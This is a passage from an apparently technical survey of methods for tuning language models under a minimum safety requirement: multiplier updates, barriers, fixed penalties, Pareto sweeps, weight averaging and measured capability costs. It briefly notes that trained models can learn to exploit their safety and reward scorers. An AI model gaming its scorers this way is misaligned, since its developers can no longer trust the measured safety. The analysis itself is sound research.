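The point circles the solution and drifts outward, with its distance from the solution growing from 1 to 1.56. Smaller steps slow the drift but do not stop it.

Tuning with a KL penalty is more stable, because the penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference model, but plain updates can still fail to converge. The same paper gives an example with two responses, one with a reward of 1 and a safety score of −0.7, and the other with a reward of 0 and a safety score of 0.3. The safety floor is 0, so the model may give the first response at most 30% of the time, which is also how often the reference model gives it. The solution is therefore to stay at the reference model with a weight of 1 on safety. With a KL penalty of 0.05 and both step sizes at 0.6, plain updates never settle there.

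A linear approximation near the solution explains why. If both updates start from the previous step's values, they settle only when the step size is below the KL penalty divided by the variance of the safety score. Here that is 0.05/0.21, or about 0.24. Smaller steps would have fixed this example but slowed training. A weaker KL penalty or more widely spread safety scores would require even smaller steps.

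Noise in the safety measurements makes the weight less stable. If individual safety scores have a standard deviation of 10, the average of 128 responses has a standard error of about 0.9. At a step size of 0.2, the weight then moves by about 0.18 per update even when the model is exactly at the floor. A limit on the unsafe rate has a similar problem, because a model that is unsafe 5% of the time will typically have a measured rate anywhere from 1% to 9% in a batch of 128. A moving average reduces the noise, but it also delays the response to real changes, which causes the weight to overshoot.

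The usual theory for plain updates therefore covers only the average over a run, not the last model. To get that average, a developer would have to save many models during training and pick one at random for each prompt. If half of the saved models have an average safety of 3 and half have 7, this mixture meets a floor of 5, but developers normally release a single model, and the last one may well be at 3.

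A simple remedy is to choose among the models saved during training. *Safe RLHF* compared models from different points in each run, using both its scorers and human judgements on a small test set. This was mainly to avoid models that had learned to exploit the scorers, but it also means that the model kept doesn't have to be the one from the last update.

### Responding to the trend

In control engineering, the plain rule is known as integral control, because the weight is a running total of past shortfalls. Proportional-integral control adds a term for how the shortfall is changing:

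$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda + K_I\, e_t + K_P\,(e_t - e_{t-1})\big)$$

Here e_t is the current shortfall, and the constants K_I and K_P set the strength of each term. While the model is still below the floor but improving, the second term is negative and slows the weight's increase. With both constants at 0.2 and the first three measurements from the phone example, the weight goes to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 instead of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, reaching the right value without overshooting.

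The extra term also amplifies noise. If one batch makes the model look 1 point less safe than it is, the plain rule raises the weight by 0.2. With the extra term, the rule raises it by 0.4, then lowers it by 0.2 at the next update.

The optimistic primal-dual method, from 2026, applies a similar idea to both the weight and the policy. At every step, it first makes a provisional update of each, using the other's most recent provisional value. It then returns to the starting point and makes the actual updates using the new provisional values, so each update is based on an estimate of the other's next value instead of its previous one.

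*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* proves that the last model of the run converges if the algorithm can choose any policy and solve each update exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat{\pi}_t)\big] + (\lambda^* - \hat{\lambda}_t)^2 \;\le\; C\rho^{\,t-1}, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1$$

The left side measures how far the policy and the weight are from the solution after t steps, and C is a constant. The bound shrinks by the same factor at every step, so the policy and the weight cannot circle the solution indefinitely. The theorem requires bounded scores, suitable step sizes, a policy that exceeds the floor, and a reference model that gives every response at least some minimum probability.

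For real networks, the bound has an additional term that depends on the error in each update and on that minimum probability, so the theorem only guarantees that the final model is somewhere near the solution. For a language model, the bound may not be informative because the minimum probability is so small. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and responses of 512 tokens, there are more than 10²³⁰⁰ possible responses, so the least likely one has a probability below 10⁻²³⁰⁰.

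In the experiment with a language model, the researchers used a simpler version. They trained the policy in the ordinary way, but in the weight update they replaced the latest shortfall with twice the latest shortfall minus the previous one. This is proportional-integral control with equal constants, applied to the logarithm of the weight. They tuned Alpaca-7B with the Safe RLHF scorers, and this optimistic version reached higher reward and higher safety than plain updates. But they deliberately chose large step sizes to make the plain method unstable. The step size for the weight was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in *Safe RLHF*, and the learning rate for the policy was about five times as high. The experiment is good evidence that the correction makes training more tolerant of poor settings, but it doesn't show that the correction helps when the settings are sensible.

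### A barrier in place of a learned weight

Dhillon and colleagues avoid the running total altogether. Their L3Ms (Lagrange Large Language Models) learn a task from examples while meeting floors on average scores. They enforce each floor with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows steeply as the model approaches the floor from above. For a single floor, the barrier amounts to using the weight

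$$\lambda = \frac{\mu}{\max(\mathbb{E}[g] - b,\; \mu^2)}$$

where μ is a positive number that the developer gradually reduces during training.

| Average safety relative to the floor | μ = 1 | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 above | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 above | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 above | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Below | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Early in training, the weight on safety hardly depends on whether the model meets the floor. By the end, it is almost zero when the model is well above the floor and large when the model is below it. Because the weight depends only on the current measurement, past shortfalls can't push it too high. The barrier also leaves a safety margin. In the earlier example with three responses, a μ of 0.1 would leave the ideal model about 0.06 above the floor.

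Starting with a tiny μ makes training unstable, so the developer reduces it step by step. Noise can still be a problem near the end, since a small error in measured safety can change the weight from 0.2 to 100. Dhillon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved convergence for this kind of problem, only for simpler ones, such as those with limits on the range of each variable. In their experiments, the barrier and learned multipliers both met the floors, but the barrier fit the task better. They also found learned multipliers extremely sensitive to the step size.

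The floors can also cover properties other than safety, such as length. One pair of L3Ms had opposite length requirements. Asked for the four main types of macromolecule in living things, the model trained for brevity only listed them, while the other added what each one does. The method also drops the KL penalty and relies on the task examples to preserve the model's abilities. This saves the memory and time needed to run a reference model, but nothing limits how much the model changes on prompts that the examples don't cover.

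### Retraining between updates

Lag is the main cause of overshoot, so another remedy is to fully retrain the model at the current weight before measuring its safety. In principle, CAID (constrained alignment via iterative dualization), the method of Zhang and colleagues, does this, then updates the weight with the plain rule and repeats. For an ideal model in the three-response example, with a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 1, the weight goes to 0.74, 1.19, 1.37 and 1.43, approaching the right value of 1.46 without overshooting.

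A guarantee also exists for noisy measurements and imperfect training. Over a long enough run, the best weight that CAID tries gives an upper bound within

$$\frac{\eta S^2}{2} + \varepsilon$$

of the lowest possible one. S² limits the average squared size of the measured shortfall, and ε is the error in each round of training. A smaller step size brings the weight closer but takes more rounds. The result concerns the best weight of the run, which need not be the last.

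Zhang and colleagues didn't fully retrain the model at every update, which would have taken a lot of computation. They started from the weight computed for an ideal model and trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) at each of four weights. The one-shot method they compared this with trains for four epochs at the first weight. Before each change of weight, they generated and scored 64 responses to each of 600 prompts. These extra measurements took about two and a half hours, bringing the total to about six hours per model. The table adds three more required gains, and the gains in helpfulness, to the earlier results for Alpaca-7B.

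| Required safety gain | Safety gain, CAID | Safety gain, one-shot | Helpfulness gain, CAID | Helpfulness gain, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 2.3 | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| 7 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 11.4 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 4.3 |

CAID missed one of the seven requirements, and the one-shot method missed five. CAID's models were more helpful in every row and safer in every row but one. The published CAID results for the first two requirements are identical to the last digit, including their confidence intervals, so one of them may be a copying error. CAID's whole 95% confidence interval lies above the required gain for only three of the seven requirements (5, 8 and 9).

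The higher helpfulness is surprising, since a better weight should mainly move the model along the trade-off. It may come from training in four stages rather than from correcting the weight. Training in four stages with a constant weight would show which. The one-shot method also did far better in Huang and colleagues' experiments, so the benefit of correcting the weight probably depends on how badly the first attempt goes.

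GPT-4o mini rated CAID's answers higher on both aims for most of the seven requirements. On 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a set of requests for testing attacks, it rated CAID's models safer at all seven requirements. When asked how to launder money undetected, the one-shot model for a required gain of 7 listed nine methods. The corresponding CAID model gave no usable advice, but its answer included the false claim that launderers would use lawful processes and report to the authorities.

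In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues set 14 pairs of requirements for harmlessness and humour on a version of Llama-2-7B. They describe the requirements as generally satisfied. By the average scores, CAID met both requirements in seven cases and narrowly missed in most of the others. The worst miss was when the requirements were gains of 0.3 in harmlessness and 1.2 in humour, and the model gained 0.18 and 0.94. Helpfulness rose by 1.11 when both requirements were 0.2 and didn't rise when both were 1.

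### Fixed penalties

All these methods add complexity to avoid choosing a number by hand. Ramirez and colleagues think this is worthwhile. In an experiment on sparsity, where the aim is a network with few non-zero parameters, they needed seven training runs to tune a fixed coefficient. They also object that a coefficient hides the requirement. A constraint makes it explicit, and a multiplier that adjusts itself can meet it in a single run. In practice, that run still has settings to choose, and *Safe RLHF* changed the floor, the starting weight and the step size between rounds.

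Pandit and colleagues prefer a fixed coefficient, but they apply it in a different way. Their method, Certifiable Safe RLHF, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\max\big(b - \mathbb{E}[g],\; 0\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The penalty is zero whenever average safety meets the floor. A weighted sum keeps paying for safety above the floor, so it lands on the floor only at one exact weight. The rectified penalty stops paying there, so any sufficiently large λ gives the same model. In the three-response example, where the floor is 0, the ideal models are:

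| λ | Weighted sum: safety | Weighted sum: reward | Rectified penalty: safety | Rectified penalty: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | 1.30 | −0.30 | 1.30 |
| 1.458 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

This works because λ\* is the rate at which the best J falls as the floor rises. A policy that falls short of the floor by some amount can gain at most λ\* times that amount in J, and the penalty subtracts λ times that amount. If λ is larger than λ\*, the policy therefore scores worse than the best policy that meets the floor. The formula also includes b, so the objection that a coefficient hides the requirement doesn't apply. The developer still has to choose λ, but only has to make it large enough.

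The theorem of Pandit and colleagues requires a larger λ than this. It limits the shortfall to ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest absolute reward. With rewards up to 10 and an allowed shortfall of 0.1, λ would have to be 100. If rewards can be negative, λ has to be twice as large, because two policies' average rewards can then differ by 2R_max. λ has to be this large because the theorem doesn't assume that any policy exceeds the floor. When some policy does, the earlier upper bound on λ\* is far more useful. In the three-response example, 2.5 is certain to be enough. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate value that they chose by trying several. Their claim that no such guarantee is possible for Lagrangian methods is too strong, since an ideal model with a KL penalty meets the floor exactly at λ\*.

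The theorem describes the best possible policy, but training still has to find it, whichever value the developer picks. Near the floor, the safety term switches on and off from one batch to the next. The model stays there only if the term is active for a share λ\*/λ of the updates, which is about one in seven if λ is 10 and λ\* is 1.458. A larger penalty makes these corrections rarer but stronger, so a misjudged batch can do more damage. A fixed penalty therefore needs small policy steps and good safety estimates, much like an adjusted weight.

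In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, Certifiable Safe RLHF beat Safe RLHF 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, counting ties as half a win. On 120 prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, it gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22, according to the new scorer that Pandit and colleagues had also used in training. But they changed the scorer and the penalty together, so we can't tell from these results how much the penalty contributed. A fair test would train with the same scorer under both rules. Until then, the main argument for the fixed penalty is its simplicity. A developer who has already computed a weight for an ideal model could try two or three times that value as the penalty, which leaves room for error without making the corrections too large.

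## Choosing a point from a measured trade-off curve

With the methods described so far, a developer must set a safety floor at the start. A developer who hasn't settled on one can produce several models, measure the safety and performance of each, and then choose. The developer can produce these models by training with different weightings of safety against performance, by averaging the parameters of models tuned for different aims, or by using methods designed to reach the Pareto frontier directly.

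### Sweeping the weight or the floor

The simplest way to trace the curve is to train one model at each of several weights. Each point takes a full training run, so the choice of weights matters, and equal steps are usually a poor choice. In the earlier example with three responses, average safety is −0.74, −0.30, 0.35, 0.76 and 0.92 at weights 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. It rises by 0.65 between weights 1 and 2 but by only 0.16 between weights 3 and 4.

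This happens because the weight sets the slope of the curve at the point where training ends up. Where the curve bends sharply, the slope changes a lot over a short distance, so evenly spaced weights produce points that bunch together there and leave the straighter stretches nearly empty. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) found the same problem in engineering when it used 100 evenly spaced weights to design a cantilever and got clusters of similar designs with large gaps between them. At one gap, a slight change in the weight switched the design from 8 bars to 12. *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2024) traces the geometrical explanation to Das and Dennis in 1997.

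*SURF* (2026) corrects for the uneven spacing by adjusting the weight so that repeated runs spread evenly along the frontier. A developer can do something similar by hand, using MoCAN's calculation to find the weights that should give evenly spaced safety levels and training only at those. The predictions can be far off, as they were for Zhang and colleagues, so it makes sense to save a run or two to fill the largest remaining gap.

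Optimistic Linear Support, an older method that *SURF* mentions, chooses each new weight using the models already trained. Suppose the developer has only two models from the four-model example: A, with 90 on performance and 60 on safety, and D, with 60 on performance and 95 on safety. Their totals tie at a weight of 30/35, or about 0.86. Training at that weight may produce a model with a higher total, such as B, with 80 on both scores. If training produces the best model for that weight and its total is no higher, training at other weights won't produce a model between A and D either.

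There may still be good models between them. When B's performance was 72, B lay in a dent in the frontier, where no weight selects it. Weights work almost as poorly on a perfectly straight stretch. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) gives an example in which all the points on the frontier tie at one weight, and every other weight selects one of the ends.

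One remedy, the weighted Tchebycheff method, is to judge each model by its worst shortfall from an ideal point that combines the best score on each aim. In the four-model example, the ideal point is 90 for performance and 95 for safety. A falls short by 0 and 35, the weaker B by 18 and 15, and D by 30 and 0. With equal weights, B wins because its worst shortfall, 18, is the smallest. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses this method to improve harnesses, the programs around a language model that build its prompts and handle its output. It also notes that the method's advantage matters only if the aims conflict. In the last round of one of its searches, a single harness was best on both.

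Another remedy is to vary the minimum safety requirement. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) maximises one aim while holding the others above adjustable thresholds, and traces a frontier by varying the threshold for harmlessness. This lets the developer choose how far apart the points are in safety, and in principle it can also find points in a dent in the curve.

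For average scores, an ideal model's frontier has no dents, as explained earlier. So if a sweep leaves a gap, the first thing to suspect is uneven spacing, and it is worth trying a weight in between before changing methods.

### Averaging the parameters of two models

Averaging is much cheaper, since two trained models give a whole curve. Lin and colleagues tested it in 2023 as a way to reduce the loss of ability from RLHF. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B to follow instructions, then repeatedly sampled several answers to each prompt and trained the model on the one with the highest reward. If θ₀ stands for the parameters before this second stage and θ for those after it, the averaged model has the parameters

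$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Changing α, the mixing proportion, takes no further training.

The competing methods were stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters, training only low-rank adapters, penalising changes to the model's outputs, and keeping a moving average during training. All of them preserved more ability at reading comprehension, translation and common-sense questions, but gave up some reward. Averaging had a better trade-off than nearly all the others. On two of three benchmarks, it also beat replaying pre-training data, even when the replayed data was up to four times the size of the RLHF data.

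Lin and colleagues then split the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging the first eight layers raised both the reward and the test scores. They argue that early layers hold basic features, such as representations of words, that are useful for both kinds of task, and that the averaged model draws on a more varied set of them. Their method, heterogeneous model averaging (HMA), gives each block its own proportion, keeps the mean of the proportions fixed, and searches for the combination with the highest reward. Six or nine blocks worked slightly worse than three, probably because the extra freedom let the search overfit the reward.

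They also applied HMA to two released 7-billion-parameter models:

| | Win rate against GPT-4 | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| with HMA | 9.3% | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| with HMA | 11.5% | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

Every score improved slightly, but none of them measures safety. The recommended setting, an α of 0.2, is a worry for anyone with a minimum safety requirement, because under the paper's formula it keeps only a fifth of the change that RLHF made.

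Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested averaging on newer models and did measure safety. They averaged pre-trained models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with the fully tuned versions, which are further apart than the two models in the 2023 experiment. For Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, the scores were:

| Share of tuned model | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Safety (ToxiGen) |
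|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 40.7 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 55.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

At a share of 0.4, the averaged model scores higher on knowledge than either the pre-trained or the tuned model, and it is much less overconfident than the tuned one. But on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, it is no safer than the pre-trained model. The first step away from full tuning, mixing in 10% of the pre-trained model, removes 28 of the 43 points of safety that tuning had added. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same step removes the whole gain. If the minimum on this test is 70, only the fully tuned model in each family is acceptable.

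Hu and colleagues argue that averaging adds no new risk, because any averaged model is at least as safe as the pre-trained model, which is already public. Their figures don't quite support this, since all nine averaged Qwen models scored lower on ToxiGen than the pre-trained one (57.8 to 59.3, against 60.3). The differences may be noise, but being as safe as a pre-trained model is a very low standard. Hu and colleagues do advise thorough safety tests before anyone uses an averaged model.

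Using a share above 1 to get a model stricter than the tuned one reduces accuracy at following instructions, which fell from 75.4% at a share of 1.1 to 10.3% at 2. A better option is to put a model tuned specifically for safety at one end of the curve, as P-SACPO does.

### Choosing which layers to average

*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) uses a safety-tuned model to repair models that became less safe when tuned for a task. It trains one set of low-rank adapters on the task and another on safe answers to harmful prompts, then averages the two sets only in layers where the task training moved the weights away from the safe direction.

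To find that direction, they subtract an unaligned model's parameters from those of its aligned version. For each layer, they project the task adapter's change onto the result and compute the cosine similarity between the change and its projection. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, the layer gets the average

$$\alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$$

and otherwise it keeps the task adapter's change, ΔW_task.

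The threshold decides how many layers change, and the mixing proportion α decides how much each one changes. Raising τ or lowering α generally makes the model safer and worse at its task, so the two settings can partly stand in for each other. A threshold that works well when α is 0.8 may be needlessly strict when α is 0.6. Djuhera and colleagues therefore advise against tuning either one in isolation. These were their best settings for models trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

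| | τ | α | Layers averaged | Maths accuracy, before and after averaging | Safe responses, before and after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.70 | 0.8 | 28 | 27.4%, 27.0% | 72.2%, 92.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.8 | 29 | 78.2%, 78.5% | 71.7%, 91.2% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.65 | 0.7 | 34 | 70.1%, 72.9% | 74.7%, 91.8% |

The models became much safer with almost no loss on the task, and averaging as few as eight layers made a large difference. The researchers picked the settings using the same maths problems and harmful prompts as in the table, so the results probably look slightly better than they would on new data. But safety also improved on a second set of harmful prompts, where Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe responses rose from 85.3% to 93.7%.

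The plots vary either τ or α while holding the other at a single value. A developer with a minimum safety requirement would do better to try a small grid of both, since each combination needs only a quick calculation on a CPU. Most of the work is in testing the resulting models.

### Training towards the frontier

Training on a weighted sum can go wrong when the two aims pull the parameters in opposite directions. The sum may then improve one aim and worsen the other, even if a slightly different update would have improved both. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, try to find that better update. Their method, RACO, starts from separate preference pairs for each aim and computes a DPO loss for each. At every training step it does the following:

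1. Compute the gradient of each loss, g₁ and g₂, and their weighted sum g₀ = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂.
2. Find the shares p₁ and p₂ of the two gradients that make the best correction, meaning the one that most helps whichever aim would improve least.
3. Cap each share at that aim's weight, so that an aim with a low weight can't take over the update.
4. Move the parameters against the corrected gradient

$$g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde g}{\|\tilde g\|}, \qquad \tilde g = \min(p_1,w_1)\,g_1 + \min(p_2,w_2)\,g_2$$

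The constant c, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction. The researchers used values from 0.4 to 0.8 for different models, so c is another setting to tune.

They prove that if training settles, it settles at a point where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. Ordinary weighted training also stops at such points, so any advantage must come from reaching a better one or from making better progress in a limited number of steps.

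The RACO paper compares RACO with two other methods, one of which is plain weighted training, using models trained at weights of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. When the models were trained to write summaries that were both good and short, RACO had the best trade-off curve for both Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1. RACO also generally had the better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, which was tested on the 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. But when harmlessness had a high weight, RACO's models were much more helpful than the others and somewhat less harmless. That may be a good trade in general, but it's the wrong one for a developer if only the more harmless models meet their minimum safety requirement.

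The judgements of GPT-5.1, which was instructed to put harmlessness first, fit this pattern. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won 53% to 77% of comparisons across all four models. With a weight of 0.2, it won less than half of its comparisons against each of its two rivals on the instruction-tuned Gemma model. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 83 prompts (for example, 63.86% is 53 out of 83). That would make the standard error about 5 percentage points, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

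Other methods also alter the training updates, but mainly to protect general abilities. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method.

Papers often compare frontiers by area, the size of the region of outcomes that the frontier dominates. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) reports a larger area than earlier methods for helpfulness and harmlessness on Safe RLHF data. Area is a poor guide for a developer with a minimum safety requirement, because the gain may be at safety levels the developer would never accept. It is also a poor measure of how many options the frontier offers. In an experiment in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), a weighted sum found only the two extreme solutions of a dented frontier, yet these covered about 97%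 of the full area. A developer learns more by comparing performance at the two or three safety levels under consideration.

### Picking a model

Once the developer has settled on a floor, the choice from the curve takes two steps: drop every model whose true safety may be below the floor, then take the best performer among the rest. Suppose at least 95% of responses must be safe, and the developer has tested five models on 1,000 prompts each. If p is the measured safe share and n the number of prompts, an approximate lower bound on the true share is

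$$p - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A model exactly at the floor has about a 5% chance of getting a lower bound above it. With invented scores, the results might be:

| Weight | Safe responses | Lower bound | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93.0% | 91.7% | 74 |
| 1 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 72 |
| 1.5 | 96.4% | 95.4% | 70 |
| 2 | 97.2% | 96.3% | 67 |
| 3 | 98.0% | 97.3% | 61 |

The model with a weight of 1 appears to meet the 95% floor, but its true safe share could easily be lower. The developer should choose the model with a weight of 1.5 and accept 2 points less performance. More testing might avoid that loss. If the measured safe share of the model with a weight of 1 were still 95.6% after 4,000 prompts, its lower bound would be 95.1%, and it would qualify.

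Testing five models gives five chances for one to pass by luck. Replacing 1.645 with 2.33 reduces each model's chance of doing so to about 1%, which keeps the chance that at least one does at or below about 5%. The model with a weight of 1.5 still passes narrowly, with a lower bound of 95.03%.

Performance scores are noisy too. If two acceptable models differ by less than the sampling error, the safer one is the sensible choice.

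### The weight as a price

As mentioned earlier, the weight that just meets a floor is the rate at which the best J (reward minus the KL penalty) falls as the floor rises. It can therefore be read as a price. In the example with three responses, the price climbs as the floor gets stricter:

| Floor on average safety | Price λ | Best J | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.46 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
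| 0.5 | 2.28 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 3.80 | −1.13 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 6.02 | −1.54 | 0.01 |

The rate of 1.46 holds only for small increases from the current floor. At that rate, raising the floor from 0 to 0.5 would reduce J by 0.73 (1.46 × 0.5), but the actual reduction is 0.92 because J falls faster as the floor rises.

The price also includes more than lost helpfulness. In this example, lost reward accounts for exactly 1 of the price at any floor, and the rest is the growing KL penalty. A high price may therefore mean that the model has to change a lot, while users lose less than the number suggests. To see what users lose, the developer can compute the slope between neighbouring models on the measured curve. In the invented results above, each extra percentage point of safe responses lowers performance by 2.5 points between weights of 1 and 1.5, and by 7.5 points between weights of 2 and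 3.

Some developers decide in advance how much performance a point of safety is worth. In *MoMHa*, Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) search for better harnesses using a total score that gives equal weight to a point of safety, a point of accuracy and a saving of 1,000 tokens. Such rates are easy to discuss, but they don't guarantee a minimum level of safety. A developer who uses a safety floor can still compare the rate it implies with a stated rate, as long as both are in the same units. If the floor implies giving up 7.5 points of performance for a point of safety, and the developer would willingly give up only 1, either the floor or the stated rate needs another look.

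In the LARA example, the performance lost per unit of added safety rose tenfold between floors of 4.25 and 4.50, so the choice of floor is worth a second look. The developer could have people read responses that score on either side of 4.25. If they see no difference in safety, the lower floor is the better choice. If the lower-scoring responses are more dangerous, the floor should stay, and the large loss is a reason to look for better training data or a better method. A small loss deserves the same attention, since it means the developer can raise the floor and give up very little performance.

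## How much capability safety tuning costs in experiments

In published experiments, the capability lost through safety tuning ranges from nothing to about half of a model's reasoning accuracy. Most of these experiments compare one model before and after tuning. The results depend heavily on how the researchers tuned the model and what they compared it with, so a developer can't directly use them to predict the loss from a given safety floor.

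### Early measurements

The first well-known figures come from InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tested GPT-3 before and after RLHF. These are the scores of the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included a few worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pre-training text mixed in |
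|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Everyday common sense (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

RLHF lowered all four scores, and mixing in pre-training text recovered most of the loss. On the kinds of prompts that OpenAI's customers sent, raters preferred the final InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, so it was more useful even where its test scores were lower. Safety probably had little to do with the drop, because, as Bai and colleagues point out, InstructGPT's training didn't include harmlessness.

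Bai and colleagues did train for harmlessness, and found that small models lost ability while large ones gained it, as described earlier. The large models improved when the prompt contained no worked examples. With examples, the tuned models did about as well as the untuned ones. This suggests that tuning mostly taught the models to recognise what kind of answer is expected, which worked examples also do. On Python problems, a good prompt helped the untuned 52-billion-parameter model slightly more than RLHF did.

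Bai and colleagues warn that extrapolating from small models could lead to wrong conclusions about alignment. They also mention that the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, which may have made the data suit large models better than small ones.

Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, come closer to isolating safety. They started from a version of Falcon 11B that already followed instructions, and trained it on 47,077 pairs of a safer and a less safe answer. They tried DPO and ten related methods, and the overall safety score rose from 57.64% to as much as 99.90%. The abstract reports that general capabilities fell, "particularly in math". The scores of three of the tuned models give a different impression:

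| | Safe responses | Successful attacks | Maths | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 64.4% | 45.6% | 1.2% | 38.7% |
| IPO | 99.9% | 0.07% | 0.5% | 27.4% |
| Robust DPO | 99.9% | 0.06% | 0.2% | 38.7% |
| NCA | 98.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 37.1% |

The model could hardly do the maths test before safety tuning, so the fall from 1.2% to 0.2% is very weak evidence of how tuning affects maths. The 11-point fall in following instructions under IPO matters more, but robust DPO reached the same safety without that loss. The paper's results section describes general performance as on par with the original model. However, none of the benchmarks tests for over-refusal, so some of the loss may have gone unmeasured.

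### Direct refusals and reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, have much more mathematical ability to lose. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the one that developed MoCAN, tested the effect of safety tuning on three of them. The main example is s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training Qwen-32B-instruct, an ordinary assistant, on examples of reasoning. That training had already raised the model's share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%.

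To restore safety, Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B for five epochs on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, once with each of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, every response consists of the same kind of short, fixed reasoning and an immediate refusal. The other is a sample from SafeChain, whose responses contain long reasoning. They measured accuracy on competition maths (AIME24), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and general maths problems (MATH500). To measure safety, they asked the model 1,000 harmful questions and had a classifier judge the answers.

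| | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| with DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |
| with SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but halved average accuracy. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 points. Huang and colleagues conclude that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety when a developer trains for one after the other. They found a similar pattern on GPQA with two more reasoning models made from the same Qwen model:

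| | DeepSeek-32B: GPQA | DeepSeek-32B: harmful | LIMO-32B: GPQA | LIMO-32B: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 55.56 | 50.7% | 49.49 | 29.5% |
| with DirectRefusal | 40.40 | 6.3% | 34.85 | 1.2% |
| with SafeChain | 54.55 | 42.1% | 41.41 | 30.5% |

On MATH500 alone, safety tuning with DirectRefusal reduced s1.1-32B's correct answers from 458 to 244. But these results are not enough to show that such losses are "unavoidable."

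One reason is that the training method was crude. Training with DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight GPUs. The data contained only harmful questions, with no maths or science to maintain the model's reasoning ability, and the tables report results for only one learning rate and number of epochs. After this training, s1.1-32B was less accurate than Qwen-32B-instruct, which had no reasoning training, so safety tuning had undone more than the benefit of the reasoning training. Among these four models, a developer who can accept 20% harmful answers should choose the original Qwen model. DirectRefusal is the best choice only if the limit is below 16.7%, and SafeChain qualifies only if the limit is at least 30.8%.

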